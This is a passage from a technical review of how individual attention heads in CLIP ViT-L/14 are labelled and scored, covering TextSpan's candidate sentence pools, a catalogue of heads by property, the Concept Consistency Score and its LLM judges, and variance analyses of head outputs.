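Gentile and colleagues compared the general pool with three larger vocabularies. The first comes from SpLiCE, an earlier method for describing CLIP's vectors with words, and contains the 10,000 most frequent single words and 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases from a large collection of captions. WordNet, a lexical database of English, has 153,000 entries, and ConceptNet 5.5, a multilingual network of general knowledge, has 1.35 million. When the researchers rebuilt directions from the heads' weight matrices as combinations of entries, ConceptNet gave the closest match with all three selection methods and at every list length they tried.

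Some of this advantage would come from size alone, since even a pool of random vectors fits better when it is larger. But the general pool and the SpLiCE vocabulary also have specific gaps. Gentile and colleagues consider the general pool's entries too broad, because sentences that summarize a scene rarely isolate a fine-grained attribute. The SpLiCE vocabulary omits entries that are very similar to one another, so it can lose distinctions such as "cherry red" versus "scarlet red". Both lack unsafe content, although Gentile and colleagues found directions for nudity and violence in CLIP's heads. TextSpan would have to describe such a direction with the closest harmless sentence. Gandelsman and colleagues' prompts did not ask ChatGPT to avoid these subjects, so the gap in their pool probably comes from ChatGPT's own restrictions.

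Adding more candidate sentences does not always produce better labels for heads. ChatGPT supplied many phrases that evoke a mood without describing anything specific, such as "Serendipitous discovery", "Vibrant vitality" and "Subtle nuance". TextSpan placed each of these three among the top five labels for at least one head. When a head receives such a label, it is hard to tell whether the head lacks a clear role or the pool lacked a concrete sentence describing that role.

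The pool also contains errors. The first label of L20.H3 is "Intrica wood carvingte", evidently a garbled form of "Intricate wood carving". Other selected sentences include "Image with a seven people" and "an image of liechtenstein". TextSpan works only with the sentences' vectors, and the vector of a garbled phrase may differ considerably from that of the intended one. A reader who silently corrects the label assumes that the two vectors are close. It is safer to correct the pool, encode it again and check whether TextSpan still selects the corrected sentence.

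Differences in wording can have a similar effect. The general pool mixes bare nouns ("A table") with full captions ("Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea"), and the templates "Picture taken in", "Image snapped in" and "Photo captured in" all express the same relation. TextSpan's score depends on the length of each projected text vector, so a template that lengthens the projection can favour its sentences whatever their subject. Using one template for all candidates reduces this risk. Repeating the selection with a second template shows which labels depend on the wording.

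### Which images supply the outputs

The list also depends on the images, because TextSpan scores a sentence by how much its dot product with the head's output varies across them. Suppose the dot product has one value for images with a certain property and another for the rest. Its variance is about 25 times as high when half the images have the property as when only 1% do. A head may therefore respond strongly to handwriting, for instance, while sentences about handwriting never reach the top of its list because few of the images contain any. Gentile and colleagues object more generally that TextSpan can give a head the wrong label because the image collection lacks some concepts. Their own method avoids this by selecting descriptions from the weights.

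Correlated properties cause a different problem. If nearly all the yellow objects in a collection are fruit, the scores for sentences about yellow and about fruit will vary together, and the head's outputs will give little basis for choosing between them. It helps to use images in which the properties of interest vary independently, such as many kinds of object in each colour. Where that isn't possible, one can run TextSpan on two quite different collections and put more trust in labels that appear for both.

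### Noticing a property that the pool lacks

The lists for many heads fit no single property. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: the head has no coherent role, the pool contains no sentences that describe its role, or the role is apparent only when several heads are considered together. The lists alone don't show which explanation applies, but a few further checks can identify gaps in the pool.

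- Compare the variance that the first few sentences explain with what the same number of principal components explain. A large gap means that the head varies along directions that the selected sentences don't cover well.
- Remove the selected directions from the outputs and find the strongest principal component of what remains. Then look at the images at its two extremes. If they differ in some visible way, that difference is a candidate for new sentences.
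- Take one image and find others with similar outputs from the same head, using the inner product of the two head outputs. Gandelsman and colleagues use this method to retrieve images that share a property such as colour or texture. It involves no text, so it can reveal a shared property that the pool doesn't mention.

To see how a gap in the pool affects a head's description, one could delete every colour sentence and rerun TextSpan on L21.H9, a head with a known role whose published list begins with four colours. If the new list resembled those of the supposedly incoherent heads, it would be more plausible that those heads seem incoherent because the pool lacks sentences about the property they represent.

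Filling a gap means adding sentences for a pattern that someone has already seen, which has the same problem as the extended general pool. Adding a similar number of sentences about other properties would provide real alternatives to the new ones. The new sentences should also be tested on images that were not used to come up with them.

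## Which properties the heads of ViT-L/14 hold

Gandelsman and colleagues published the first five descriptions for each of the 64 late heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the version trained on LAION-2B. In 31 of the 64 lists, at least four of the five descriptions fit the same everyday property, and in 19 of those all five do. The other 33 lists mix several subjects or contain phrases too vague to classify.

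These totals depend on how broadly one defines each property. Four of the five descriptions of L21.H10 involve people (a winking face, toddlers, a teacher and a group of seven), but they have little else in common, so the count leaves this head out. A broader definition would include it and two or three others. Madasu and colleagues later replaced this kind of judgement with numerical consistency scores.

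### A catalogue of the clear heads

The table lists the 31 heads by property, with sample descriptions from one or more of the heads in each row.

| Property | Heads | Sample descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | L21.H0, L21.H9, L22.H10, L22.H11, L23.H8 | "Image with a pink color", "A charcoal gray color" |
| Named places | L21.H1, L21.H11, L22.H13, L23.H6 | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Image taken in Thailand" |
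| Kinds of place | L20.H6, L22.H2, L23.H3 | "Urban subway station", "Modern airport terminal" |
| Named places and kinds of place | L20.H8, L21.H13, L22.H12 | "Photo taken in Borneo", "Quiet rural farmhouse" |
| Everyday objects | L21.H7, L22.H3, L23.H7 | "A thimble", "A scarf", "A ladder" |
| Number | L20.H4, L23.H10 | "Image with five subjects", "The number fifteen" |
| People | L21.H2, L23.H4 | "A photo of a man", "Playful siblings" |
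| Animals | L22.H6, L23.H2 | "Majestic soaring birds", "Image with a penguin" |
| Texture and pattern | L22.H0, L23.H12 | "Image with houndstooth patterns", "Striped design" |
| Shape | L22.H1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Letters | L22.H8 | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter X" |
| Seasons | L22.H7 | "Crisp autumn leaves", "Blossoming springtime blooms" |
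| Natural features | L23.H5 | "A meadow", "Flowing water bodies" |
| Artistic or photographic style | L23.H13 | "Surreal digital collage", "Candid documentary photography" |

The shape head, L22.H1, is among the most convincing. Its other two descriptions are "Rectangular object" and "A sphere", so all five name different shapes, none tied to a particular kind of object. L22.H7 has one description for each of the four seasons and a fifth, "Posed shot", that doesn't fit.

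The five descriptions of L22.H8 differ only in the letter they name. Because TextSpan removes each chosen direction from the other candidates, the later descriptions mostly represent differences between letters. This suggests that the head's output varies with which letters appear in an image, as well as whether it contains writing. The differences could also reflect other associations of single letters, such as X with X-rays.

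### Several heads for one property

Colour is the top theme of five heads, and they appear to cover different aspects of it. The lists for L21.H9 (blue, purple, pink and orange) and L22.H10 (yellow, orange, green and pink) are mostly hues. L21.H0 and L22.H11 mainly concern the contrast between colour and monochrome, with descriptions such as "Vintage sepia tones" and "High-contrast black and white". L23.H8 includes both kinds of description, with four hues and "Timeless black and white". A sixth head, L22.H14, lists silver, white and charcoal gray alongside "Play of light and shadow" and "Cloudy sky", so brightness may describe it better than colour.

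Ten heads concern places. Four of these have only named locations in their top five descriptions, and their lists overlap in pairs. L21.H1 and L22.H13 share the southeastern United States, the Netherlands and the Australian bushlands, while L21.H11 and L23.H6 share Alberta and the Arizona desert. With 3,498 candidate descriptions, overlaps of this size would be very unlikely if the heads' outputs were unrelated, so the two heads in each pair probably add similar information to the image vector.

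The lists for L20.H6, L22.H2 and L23.H3 describe kinds of place instead, such as a city square or a home interior. In their main table, Gandelsman and colleagues separate the two groups, calling L21.H11 a "Geo-locations" head and L22.H2 a "Locations" head. The separation doesn't hold for L22.H12, whose descriptions include the Namib Desert and the Brazilian rainforest as well as an ocean sunset, a countryside sunrise and a city at night. The last three would also fit a head that responds to the time of day.

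The same description can appear in heads whose lists are otherwise quite different. "An image with dogs" is among the top five for six heads, including the animal heads L22.H6 and L23.H2, the people head L21.H2 and the mixed head L21.H4. The images used to find the descriptions may contribute to this. If the heads' outputs came from ImageNet, as in the paper's other experiments, dogs would account for much of the variation in them, because more than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds.

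Several heads convey the same property, so removing one of them may not remove the property from the image vector. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore ablated all the heads they had labelled as location heads to suppress location information.

### Numbers of people and printed numerals

Gandelsman and colleagues label L23.H10 "Counting". Its first two descriptions concern groups of six subjects and four people. The other three, "An image of the number 3", "An image of the number 10" and "The number fifteen", most naturally describe pictures of numerals. A photograph of three people looks little like a photograph of a house number 3, so the label covers two abilities that a network could have separately.

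The head may convey quantity in general, producing similar outputs for three people and for a printed 3. It might instead detect groups in one part of its output and numerals in another. Or it might respond only to groups, and the numeral sentences were listed because CLIP's text encoder gives "the number 3" a vector close to that of "three people". Comparing the head's outputs for images of printed numerals and images of the same number of objects could help distinguish these cases. If the outputs for a printed 3 resembled those for three objects more than those for five, the head would have some general representation of quantity.

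Other heads suggest that group size and numerals can be represented separately. The top five descriptions for L20.H4 include a pair, a trio, five subjects and seven people, but no numerals. Those for L20.H12 include the numbers 10 and 5 but no groups of people, though the other three are a grainy film effect, a detailed illustration and a beach sunset. Even L20.H4 may not count, because a head could distinguish a crowd from a portrait without distinguishing six people from seven.

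### The texture list with two addresses

The main table and the appendix give different descriptions for one head, L23.H12. The main table lists five textures: pointillism, woven basket design, barcode arrangement, houndstooth and quilted fabric. The appendix lists the same five, in the same order, for L22.H0, and gives polka dots, stripes, checks, pointillism and the Galápagos Islands for L23.H12.

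The appendix is more likely to be right than the main table. It covers all 64 heads, including a separate list for L23.H12, and its lists for the other eight heads in the main table match the table's apart from one small difference in wording. The main table probably shows the list of L22.H0 under the wrong head number. This doesn't undermine the claim that some heads specialize in texture or pattern, since four of the five descriptions in the appendix for L23.H12 are also patterns. But the head to remove or inspect for woven and quilted textures is probably L22.H0.

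### Heads with no single theme

Many lists look quite different from those in the main table:

- **L20.H3:** a garbled phrase about wood carving, Spain, Bora Bora, a preschool teacher and "A breeze".
- **L20.H5:** Samoa, "Urban nostalgia", the letter K, the Colorado Rockies and "Serendipitous discovery".
- **L21.H4:** dogs, a bridge, the letter R, "Dramatic skies" and "Ancient castle walls".
- **L21.H12:** a grainy film effect, close-up plant photography, a laptop, "Vintage nostalgia" and a mountain retreat.

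With effort, a reader can find a partial theme in some of these. Two descriptions of L21.H12 concern old photographs and a third concerns a photographic technique, so the head might have something to do with style. But the laptop and the mountain retreat don't fit, and many lists of five would seem to have a theme if two descriptions could be ignored.

The descriptions for L23.H14 are dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish, bikes and boats. Three are animals and two are vehicles, so neither group reaches the threshold of four. All five could still belong together as things that move, or as typical main subjects of a photograph. A head can have a consistent role with no ordinary name, and a search for familiar properties such as colour and shape will classify it as mixed.

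### From layer 20 to layer 23

The lists become clearer through the first three of the four layers.

| Layer | At least four descriptions on one property | All five on one property | Descriptions that refer to a real location (of 80) | Heads with such a description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 of 16 heads | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| 21 | 7 of 16 | 4 | 20 | 7 |
| 22 | 11 of 16 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 23 | 10 of 16 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

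Layer 20 has few clear heads, while layer 22 has the most. Layer 23 has about as many as layer 22 by the looser standard but far fewer by the stricter one. Each layer has 16 heads and the count involves a good deal of judgement, so a difference of one or two heads means little. But the rise from layer 20 to layer 22 is too large to depend on a few doubtful cases.

The last two columns show the same trend and require less judgement, because it is usually obvious whether a description refers to a real location. In layer 20, such descriptions appear in 12 of the 16 heads, often beside unrelated ones. In layer 23, five of the six location descriptions belong to a single head. Sentences about locations may serve as a catch-all in the earlier layer, since "Photo taken in Namib Desert" can stand for sand, heat, emptiness or a certain light. All four layers used the same pool of descriptions, so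 the pool's contents alone can't explain why these sentences appear in fewer heads in later layers.

A likely reason some heads have mixed lists is that TextSpan covers only direct contributions. A head in layer 20 also supplies information to three later layers. If that is its main function, its direct contribution may be a by-product without a clear meaning in the joint space. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited because it ignores indirect effects. This explanation applies less to later layers. In layer 23, only the layer's own MLP comes after the heads, so the mixed lists for heads such as L23.H1 and L23.H9 need another explanation.

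### Two visual checks

Gandelsman and colleagues use two kinds of image retrieval to check whether the descriptions fit. The first finds the images that best match a description. For selected heads, they show the top four images for the first sentence and report that these match the text. For three heads chosen at random, they report a match only in "most cases".

The second check starts from an image. It compares the head output for a query image $I$ with the output for every other image $I'$ and retrieves those with the largest inner product:

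$$\text{similarity}(I, I') = \langle c^{l,h}(I),\, c^{l,h}(I') \rangle$$

Each head thus measures similarity in its own way. For one query image, a colour head retrieves pictures of black-and-white objects, while a counting head retrieves pictures with two objects. On their project page, which shows eight neighbours per query, Gandelsman and colleagues call these measures "emergent similarity metrics" because CLIP was not trained to measure colour or number separately. The method can also be used for search, for instance to find images with a similar texture whatever they depict.

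This check does not depend on the candidate pool, and it compares heads directly. If two heads retrieve different images for the same query, the difference must come from the heads.

The formula has a weakness, however, because it uses outputs that still contain the head's average. Write each output as the average $c_{\text{avg}}$ plus a deviation, $d$ for the query and $d'$ for the candidate. The similarity then becomes

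$$\|c_{\text{avg}}\|^2 + \langle c_{\text{avg}}, d\rangle + \langle c_{\text{avg}}, d'\rangle + \langle d, d'\rangle$$

The first two terms are the same for every candidate, so they don't affect the ranking. The third depends only on the candidate, so it favours the same images whatever the query. Only the last term compares how the two images differ from the average. Subtracting the average from all outputs before the search leaves only this term.

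Heatmaps, which show how much each image patch contributes to one described direction of a head, provide some further support. In one example from Gandelsman and colleagues, regions with triangles contribute most to the direction labelled as an isosceles triangle. In another, the leading description for the geolocation head L22.H13 is "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contribute most to it show the Eiffel Tower. This suggests that such a head might work by recognizing landmarks, which would be enough to name many places.

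### Why selected examples are weak evidence

The main table lists nine heads, all with a clear theme. In the table's numbering, six are from layer 22 and none are from layer 20. Only about half of the late heads in the full appendix specialize, so the table alone makes specialization look more common than it is. The illustrated queries and heads are also a selection, and without a score, readers can't tell how often a colour head retrieves images that don't match in colour.

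Even if the heads were chosen without bias, the first check could still mislead, because it shows only the top four of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. Suppose that 1% of the images contain a triangle, and that a head's score for "triangle" follows a normal distribution, with a mean two standard deviations higher for images with a triangle than for the rest. On average, more than 90% of the top four images would then contain a triangle. The head would look like a triangle detector, even though the presence of triangles would account for only about 4% of the variance in its score.

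The first check also doesn't show that a description is specific to its head. Many heads may carry some information that distinguishes pictures of dogs, and any of them might return dogs for "An image with dogs". A useful control would be to search for the same description with every late head. Clearly better matches from the head whose list contains the description than from the others would support a specialized role.

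For the second check, one could label images by colour, number of objects and location, then count how often a head's nearest neighbours share each property with the query image. The same counts for the complete CLIP image vector would be the baseline. A colour head's neighbours should match the query's colour more often than the complete vector's neighbours do, and match its number of objects or location less often.

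Readers can try both kinds of search with CLIP-InterpreT, an interactive tool from Madasu and colleagues. Its five analyses include a search by property and searches for a single head's nearest neighbours to a given image or text. Trying new queries lets readers rely less on published examples, but judging the results by eye still gives no error rate.

### Three explanations for the unclear heads

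The three explanations that Gandelsman and colleagues give for unclear heads lead to different expectations about what closer inspection would find.

A head with no coherent role may still be useful to CLIP, because training does not require the information in one head to be related. L21.H4 could carry information about dogs in one direction of its output and about buildings in another. A larger pool of candidate descriptions might then make the individual descriptions more precise, but the list as a whole would still mix unrelated subjects. The properties that nearest neighbours share with a query would also vary from query to query.

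If the pool has no sentences for a head's property, the images the head groups together should still have something recognizable in common, even though its descriptions don't. L23.H15 is plausibly such a head. Its list starts with "Resonant harmony" and "Subtle nuance", but continues with cheeks, an emotional gaze and a garbled phrase about a children's scene. The concrete descriptions suggest faces or feelings, and the pool may lack a sentence for the exact distinction.

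Several heads could share a role. Suppose one head adds $u + w$ to the image vector and another adds $u - w$, where $u$ varies with the season and $w$ with something unrelated. TextSpan would find a mixture of the two in each head. But CLIP adds the two outputs, which gives $2u$, so together the heads convey only the season.

If this explanation is correct, TextSpan should return a clearer list for the summed outputs of the right group of heads than for any single head in the group. Testing every pair of the 33 unclear heads would take 528 runs, which is feasible, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with group size. With so many combinations, some would produce a clear list by chance, so the test would also need a control that sums the two heads' outputs from different, randomly matched images.

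## Scoring how well a head keeps to one property

The figure of 31 clear heads in ViT-L/14 depends on one reader's view of which descriptions belong together. In 2024, to get numbers they could compare across models, Madasu and colleagues labelled each head with one property, then counted how many of its five descriptions fit that label. A head's score therefore depends on its label as well as its descriptions.

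### From five descriptions to one label

TextSpan outputs a list of sentences for each head, but no label for the property they share. Madasu and colleagues labelled five heads by hand and put those lists and labels into a prompt for ChatGPT, which then labelled the remaining heads by following the examples (in-context learning). The last four layers of the six models hold 320 heads, so nearly all the labels came from ChatGPT.

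*Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) uses the same procedure and lists many of the labels. For heads with an obvious theme, the labels are what most readers would choose. In the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14, L22.H1 is labelled "Shapes", L22.H8 "Letters" and L22.H6 "Animals".

Mixed lists are harder to label, because ChatGPT has to give an answer even for these. It labelled some "Diverse" or "Varied", which in effect means that the descriptions have no common property, and gave others a label that covers almost anything, such as "Descriptive". This difference in wording greatly affects the scores.

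### The association and entanglement scores

The association score is the share of heads with at least three descriptions that match the label. If $n_h$ is the number of matching descriptions for head $h$, and $H$ is the number of heads, then

$$\text{association} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}[n_h \geq 3]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Madasu and colleagues judged the matches by hand. For LAION's ViT-L/14 the score is 0.562, or 36 of the 64 heads. A head counts as much when two of its five descriptions are unrelated as when all five match.

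Madasu and colleagues define the entanglement score as the "mean frequency" with which heads have the same label, and treat lower values as better. They don't give a formula, but all six published values correspond to a whole number of heads out of 48 or 64, so the score is probably a fraction of heads. That still leaves at least two readings. For four heads labelled "Colors", "Colors", "Shapes" and "Letters", the score is 2/4 if it counts every head that shares its label with another, or 1/4 if it counts only repetitions of an earlier label.

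On either reading, having two colour heads counts as a fault, although each may usefully handle a different aspect of colour. In LAION's ViT-L/14, L21.H9 responds to hues and L21.H0 to monochrome tones, but both are labelled "Colors". More specific labels would have lowered the entanglement score without any change in the model.

The score also misses a more serious kind of entanglement, in which one head mixes several properties. Such a head would count as perfectly separate from the others if its label were unusual. The wording of labels may also affect the score, since the published labels include "Location" and "Locations", and "Diverse", "Diversity", "Varied" and "Variety". A program that compares labels letter by letter would treat these as different properties.

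Broad labels improve the association score and worsen the entanglement score. If every head had the label "Images", both scores would be close to 1.

### The Concept Consistency Score

The Concept Consistency Score (CCS) keeps the count itself instead of applying a threshold of three. If $T_1, \dots, T_5$ are a head's top five descriptions and $C_h$ is its label, then

$$\text{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}[T_i \text{ aligns with } C_h]$$

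*Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency* uses GPT-4o alone, instead of a human judge, to decide whether each description aligns with the label. The revised version of the study, *Pruning the Paradox*, counts a description only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet all accept it.

The stricter rule guards against a single lenient judge, but it also lets any one judge reject a description. If each of the three judges independently rejected 10% of fitting descriptions, together they would reject 27%, and a head whose five descriptions all fit would score 5 only about a fifth of the time. Real judges probably make many of the same mistakes, so the loss would be smaller.

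To summarize a whole model, Madasu and colleagues use CCS@K, the share of heads whose score is exactly $K$:

$$\text{CCS@}K = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}[\text{CCS}(h) = K]$$

$H$ is described as the total number of heads in the model, but the published values are fractions of the 48 or 64 heads in the last four layers. CCS@5 for LAION's ViT-L/14 is 0.328, which is 21 of 64 heads. Those 21 heads are about 5% of all 384 heads in the model.

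For their experiments, Madasu and colleagues call a score of 5 high, 3 moderate, and 0 or 1 low. Heads that score 2 or 4 belong to none of these groups. LAION's ViT-L/14 has 26 such heads, 19 of which score 4.

### Scoring three heads

Madasu and colleagues publish the scores of several example heads but not the verdict on each description. The likely verdicts for the three heads below are easy to reconstruct.

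| Head | Label | Descriptions that fit | Descriptions that do not fit | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22.H10 | "Animals" | Grouse, donkey, penguin, leopard print, reptile | None | 5 |
| L23.H0 | "Material" | Wood carving, woven fabric, shattered glass | Night lighting, food | 3 |
| L21.H6 | "Professions" | Animal trainer | Pizzerias, motor race, street fashion, leg | At most 1 |

The fourth animal description reads in full "Image with leopard print patterns", which could also describe a scarf. GPT-4o must have accepted it as an animal description, since the head scores 5. A stricter judge would have given the head 4, leaving it out of the high group. One doubtful verdict can thus decide whether a head is included in a later experiment.

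The label for L21.H6 seems to come from a single description, the animal trainer. A label such as "City life" might have fitted the pizzerias, the street fashion and perhaps the motor race. The head would still have had a loose theme at best, but its score would have been higher. So a low CCS can result from a poor label as well as from a mixed list. One remedy would be to score several candidate labels and keep the best. Random lists would also score higher under that rule, so they would have to be scored the same way as a baseline.

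L21.H6 also shows that the lists can vary slightly. Gandelsman and colleagues give the same first four descriptions for this head, but their fifth is a countryside sunrise instead of a leg. Neither fits "Professions", so the score stays the same.

The head number in the first row, L22.H10, is probably wrong. Only the two ViT-L/14 models have a layer 22, and in the full list of high-scoring heads, LAION's L22.H10 is labelled "Colors" and OpenAI's L22.H10 does not appear. Two heads in layer 22 are labelled "Animals" with a score of 5, LAION's L22.H6 and OpenAI's L22.H13. The published descriptions for LAION's L22.H6 differ from those in the example, so the example most likely shows OpenAI's L22.H13. The "People" example has a similar error. It is numbered L23.H11, but in Gandelsman and colleagues' lists the people head is L23.H4, and the descriptions for L23.H11 begin with the letters N and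 J. It is worth checking a head's number against the full lists before removing it.

### Checking the judges against a person

To test GPT-4o's verdicts, Madasu and colleagues took 50 descriptions from three models, and one of them judged whether each description was related to its label. They measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

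Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.76 for OpenAI's ViT-B/32, 0.68 for LAION's ViT-B/16 and 0.76 for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. *Pruning the Paradox* reports higher kappas, of 0.81 to 0.83, on 100 descriptions from three models, again with one author as annotator.

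Even the higher kappa values allow for errors in many scores. If both sides accept 60% of the descriptions, chance agreement is 52%, and a kappa of 0.82 corresponds to about 91% matching verdicts. A CCS combines five verdicts, so if disagreements are independent, at least one verdict will differ from the human one in about 36% of heads. Most of these heads' scores would change by only one point, but that is enough to move a head out of the high group, which requires a score of 5.

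Madasu and colleagues also report Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations as further evidence of agreement, but these add little to the kappa. For yes-or-no verdicts the two correlations are mathematically equal, which is why they match in each row of the results.

The check used only one annotator, so it can't measure how much people differ. That annotator also helped design the score, and an outsider might judge some descriptions differently. Most importantly, the check doesn't test whether the labels themselves are informative. A person and a language model can easily agree that a description fits a label as broad as "Descriptive", which raises the measured agreement.

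People judged the matches for the older association score by hand. By that method, 36 heads in LAION's ViT-L/14 had at least three matching descriptions. With GPT-4o as the judge, 54 heads have a CCS of at least 3, and the count is also higher in the other five models. GPT-4o may be more lenient than the people who judged in 2024, or the labels may have become broader between the two studies. Either way, the two scores are not interchangeable, even at the same threshold.

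### Broad labels and perfect scores

The clearest weakness of the CCS is that a head can score 5 even when its label names no specific property. Of the 21 heads in LAION's ViT-L/14 that score 5, 17 are in the earlier catalogue of clear heads. The other four, with their labels, are L20.H14 ("Descriptions"), L21.H5 ("Descriptive"), L22.H5 ("Visual") and L23.H9 ("Descriptive").

According to Gandelsman and colleagues, the descriptions for L23.H9 are an ornate cathedral, a reptile, a seagull, a clover and space exploration. Those for L23.H1 are a retro diner, an athlete, a futuristic bioreactor, retro gaming and an antique artifact. Neither list has an obvious theme, but ChatGPT labelled L23.H9 "Descriptive" and L23.H1 "Diverse", so L23.H9 scores 5 and L23.H1 at most 1. The difference in scores seems to come mainly from the choice of label.

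Across all six models, 79 heads score 5. Of these, 31 (39%) have broad labels: thirteen "Objects", ten "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", five "Subjects" and three "Visual". A head with a broad label can still be consistent. The "Objects" head L22.H3 lists legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table, which are at least all concrete things. L20.H4, one of the two number heads in the catalogue, is labelled "Subjects", though "Number" would be more informative.

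A simple correction would be to count how many sentences in the whole candidate pool fit each label. If 90% of the pool fits "Descriptive", five random sentences would all fit it 59% of the time. If 5% fits "Colors", the same would happen about once in three million draws. A score of 5 would then be strong evidence of a theme for "Colors" but almost none for "Descriptive".

GPT-4o can also apply the same label more strictly to one head than to another. LAION's L20.H2 and L20.H8 both have the label "Locations" and a score of 3. The published list for L20.H8 has three named places, so GPT-4o must have rejected its "serene oceanside scene". The list for L20.H2 has only one named place, Laos, so GPT-4o must have accepted two other descriptions, most plausibly "Remote alpine chalet" and "Desert sandstorm". Both inferences assume that the lists were the same in both studies.

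### Five descriptions of unequal weight

Five descriptions are a small sample. If 80% of a head's longer list fits its label, and the top five behave like random draws from that list, the head would score 5 in 33% of cases, 4 in 41%, and 3 or less in 26%. A head that scores 4 may therefore be as consistent as one that scores 5. Scoring 20 descriptions would reduce this noise but would include TextSpan's later, less reliable descriptions.

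The CCS also weights all five descriptions equally, although TextSpan's first choice often explains much more variance than its fifth. For example, a head's five descriptions might explain 12%, 5%, 4%, 3% and 2% of its variance. If only the first doesn't fit the label, the head scores 4, even though the four that fit explain 14% of the variance, barely more than the first alone. If all five fit, the head gets a perfect score, but 74% of its variance is still unexplained.

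A weighted score could use the variance $v_i$ that TextSpan removes in round $i$ and the head's total variance $V$:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{1}{V} \sum_{i=1}^{5} v_i\, \mathbb{1}[T_i \text{ aligns with } C_h]$$

The invented head would score 0.14 in the first case and 0.26 in the second. TextSpan already computes everything this needs except the verdicts. The weighted score would still depend on the label.

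### Starting from the property instead

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) avoids labels by choosing the property in advance, then measuring how much of each head's output can be reconstructed from words for that property. The method works on models that generate text. These models have an unembedding matrix, which converts internal vectors into scores for possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Each row of the matrix is the direction for one token, so the rows can serve the same purpose as the sentence vectors in TextSpan.

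The score for one head takes four steps:

1. Choose a property and a list of words for it, such as the names of colours. The list can come from a person, from the class names of a dataset or from another language model.
2. Keep only the rows of the unembedding matrix that belong to these words.
3. Collect the head's outputs for many inputs, averaging over the positions in each text or image. Run SOMP, the greedy method related to TextSpan, on these outputs with the reduced matrix as its dictionary, typically for 50 rounds.
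4. Calculate the share of the head's variance that the resulting reconstruction explains.

The score is the share of variance explained, as for TextSpan, but all the directions come from one property's word list. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a list with only "red" would score 5/6, one with only "blue" would score 1/6, and one with both would score 1. Scoring every head this way ranks them for the chosen property.

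Basile and colleagues tested the method on the language model Mistral-7B and on four models that take images as well as text: LLaVA-NeXT in two sizes (7B and 13B), Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They did not score the heads of CLIP's image encoder. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, they found that the heads with the highest colour scores matter for colour words. Reversing the sign of the outputs of the top 16 cut the number of colour words in the model's image captions to 18% of the original, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 91%. They also tried a simpler ranking based on the logit lens, which reads token scores directly from internal vectors. Reversing the 16 heads it picked left 76% of the colour words, and reversing random heads caused no reduction.

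The choice of words can still skew which heads SOMP picks. In Gemma3, some sentiment words consist of several tokens, and with the full list SOMP picked heads that specialize in producing individual letters, so Basile and colleagues had to restrict the list to single-token words. They also warn that incomplete or noisy lists can bias the selection.

The same approach could score CLIP heads if sentences about one property replaced the tokens. But once the sentences are projected into a head's 64-dimensional space, even 50 random directions explain most of the variance. The test would therefore need either fewer rounds or unprojected sentences, and a list of colour sentences would have to explain more of the variance than random lists of the same length.

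A high score for colour also would not show that a head keeps to colour. If colour sentences explained 20% of a head's variance and place sentences another 20%, the head could rank near the top for both. Measuring specialization would require scoring each head on several properties and comparing the results.

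## Looking inside a head: is its role one direction or many?

A label such as "Colors" describes a whole head, but each head in ViT-L/14 can write in 64 independent directions. One direction might carry all the colour information while the other 63 carry unrelated information, or each might carry a different hue. A list of five sentences, and any consistency score based on it, can be the same in both cases. Basile and colleagues examine the directions along which a head's outputs vary across images, while Gentile and colleagues take the directions from the head's weights.

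### How a head's variance is spread

The table gives averages over the 16 heads of a layer in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, which Basile and colleagues calculated from ImageNet images.

| Layer | Variance explained by the first component | Components needed for 99% of the variance | Estimated number of underlying variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33 | 20 |
| 7 | 18% | 55 | 27 |
| 14 | 11% | 62 | 30 |
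| 20 | 9% | 62 | 26 |
| 23 | 9% | 60 | 19 |

The first component's share of the variance falls from about half in the earliest layers to about a tenth in the late ones. Four other large vision transformers show a similar decline, including DINOv2, which learns from images alone, so training with text can't be the cause. A tenth is still well above the 1.6% that each of the 64 directions would explain in an even split. These figures are averages across heads, so a single head may be far above them. For example, layer 23 would have the same average if the first component explained half the variance in one head and about 6% in each of the other 15.

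The last column comes from TwoNN, which estimates how many variables are needed to describe a set of points from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. Unlike principal component analysis, it can account for curved shapes. Hue is a single variable, but a head that arranged hues in a circle would need two linear directions to represent it. In layer 23, the outputs extend over about 60 linear directions, but TwoNN estimates that about 19 variables are enough to describe them.

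A low share of variance on the first component is therefore not evidence that a head represents more than one property. Suppose a head only distinguished the 26 letters, all equally common and equally different from one another. Its outputs would vary along 25 directions, each with 4% of the variance. Finding out whether a head specializes in one property requires looking at what the directions represent as well as how much variance they explain.

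### Describing only the first component

Basile and colleagues gave each of the 64 late heads a score for how well TextSpan's five sentences agree with the five that Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (OMP) fits to the first component alone. This agreement score is

$$Z = \frac{\left|\text{sim}(\text{TS}, \text{OMP}_1) - \mu\right|}{\sigma}$$

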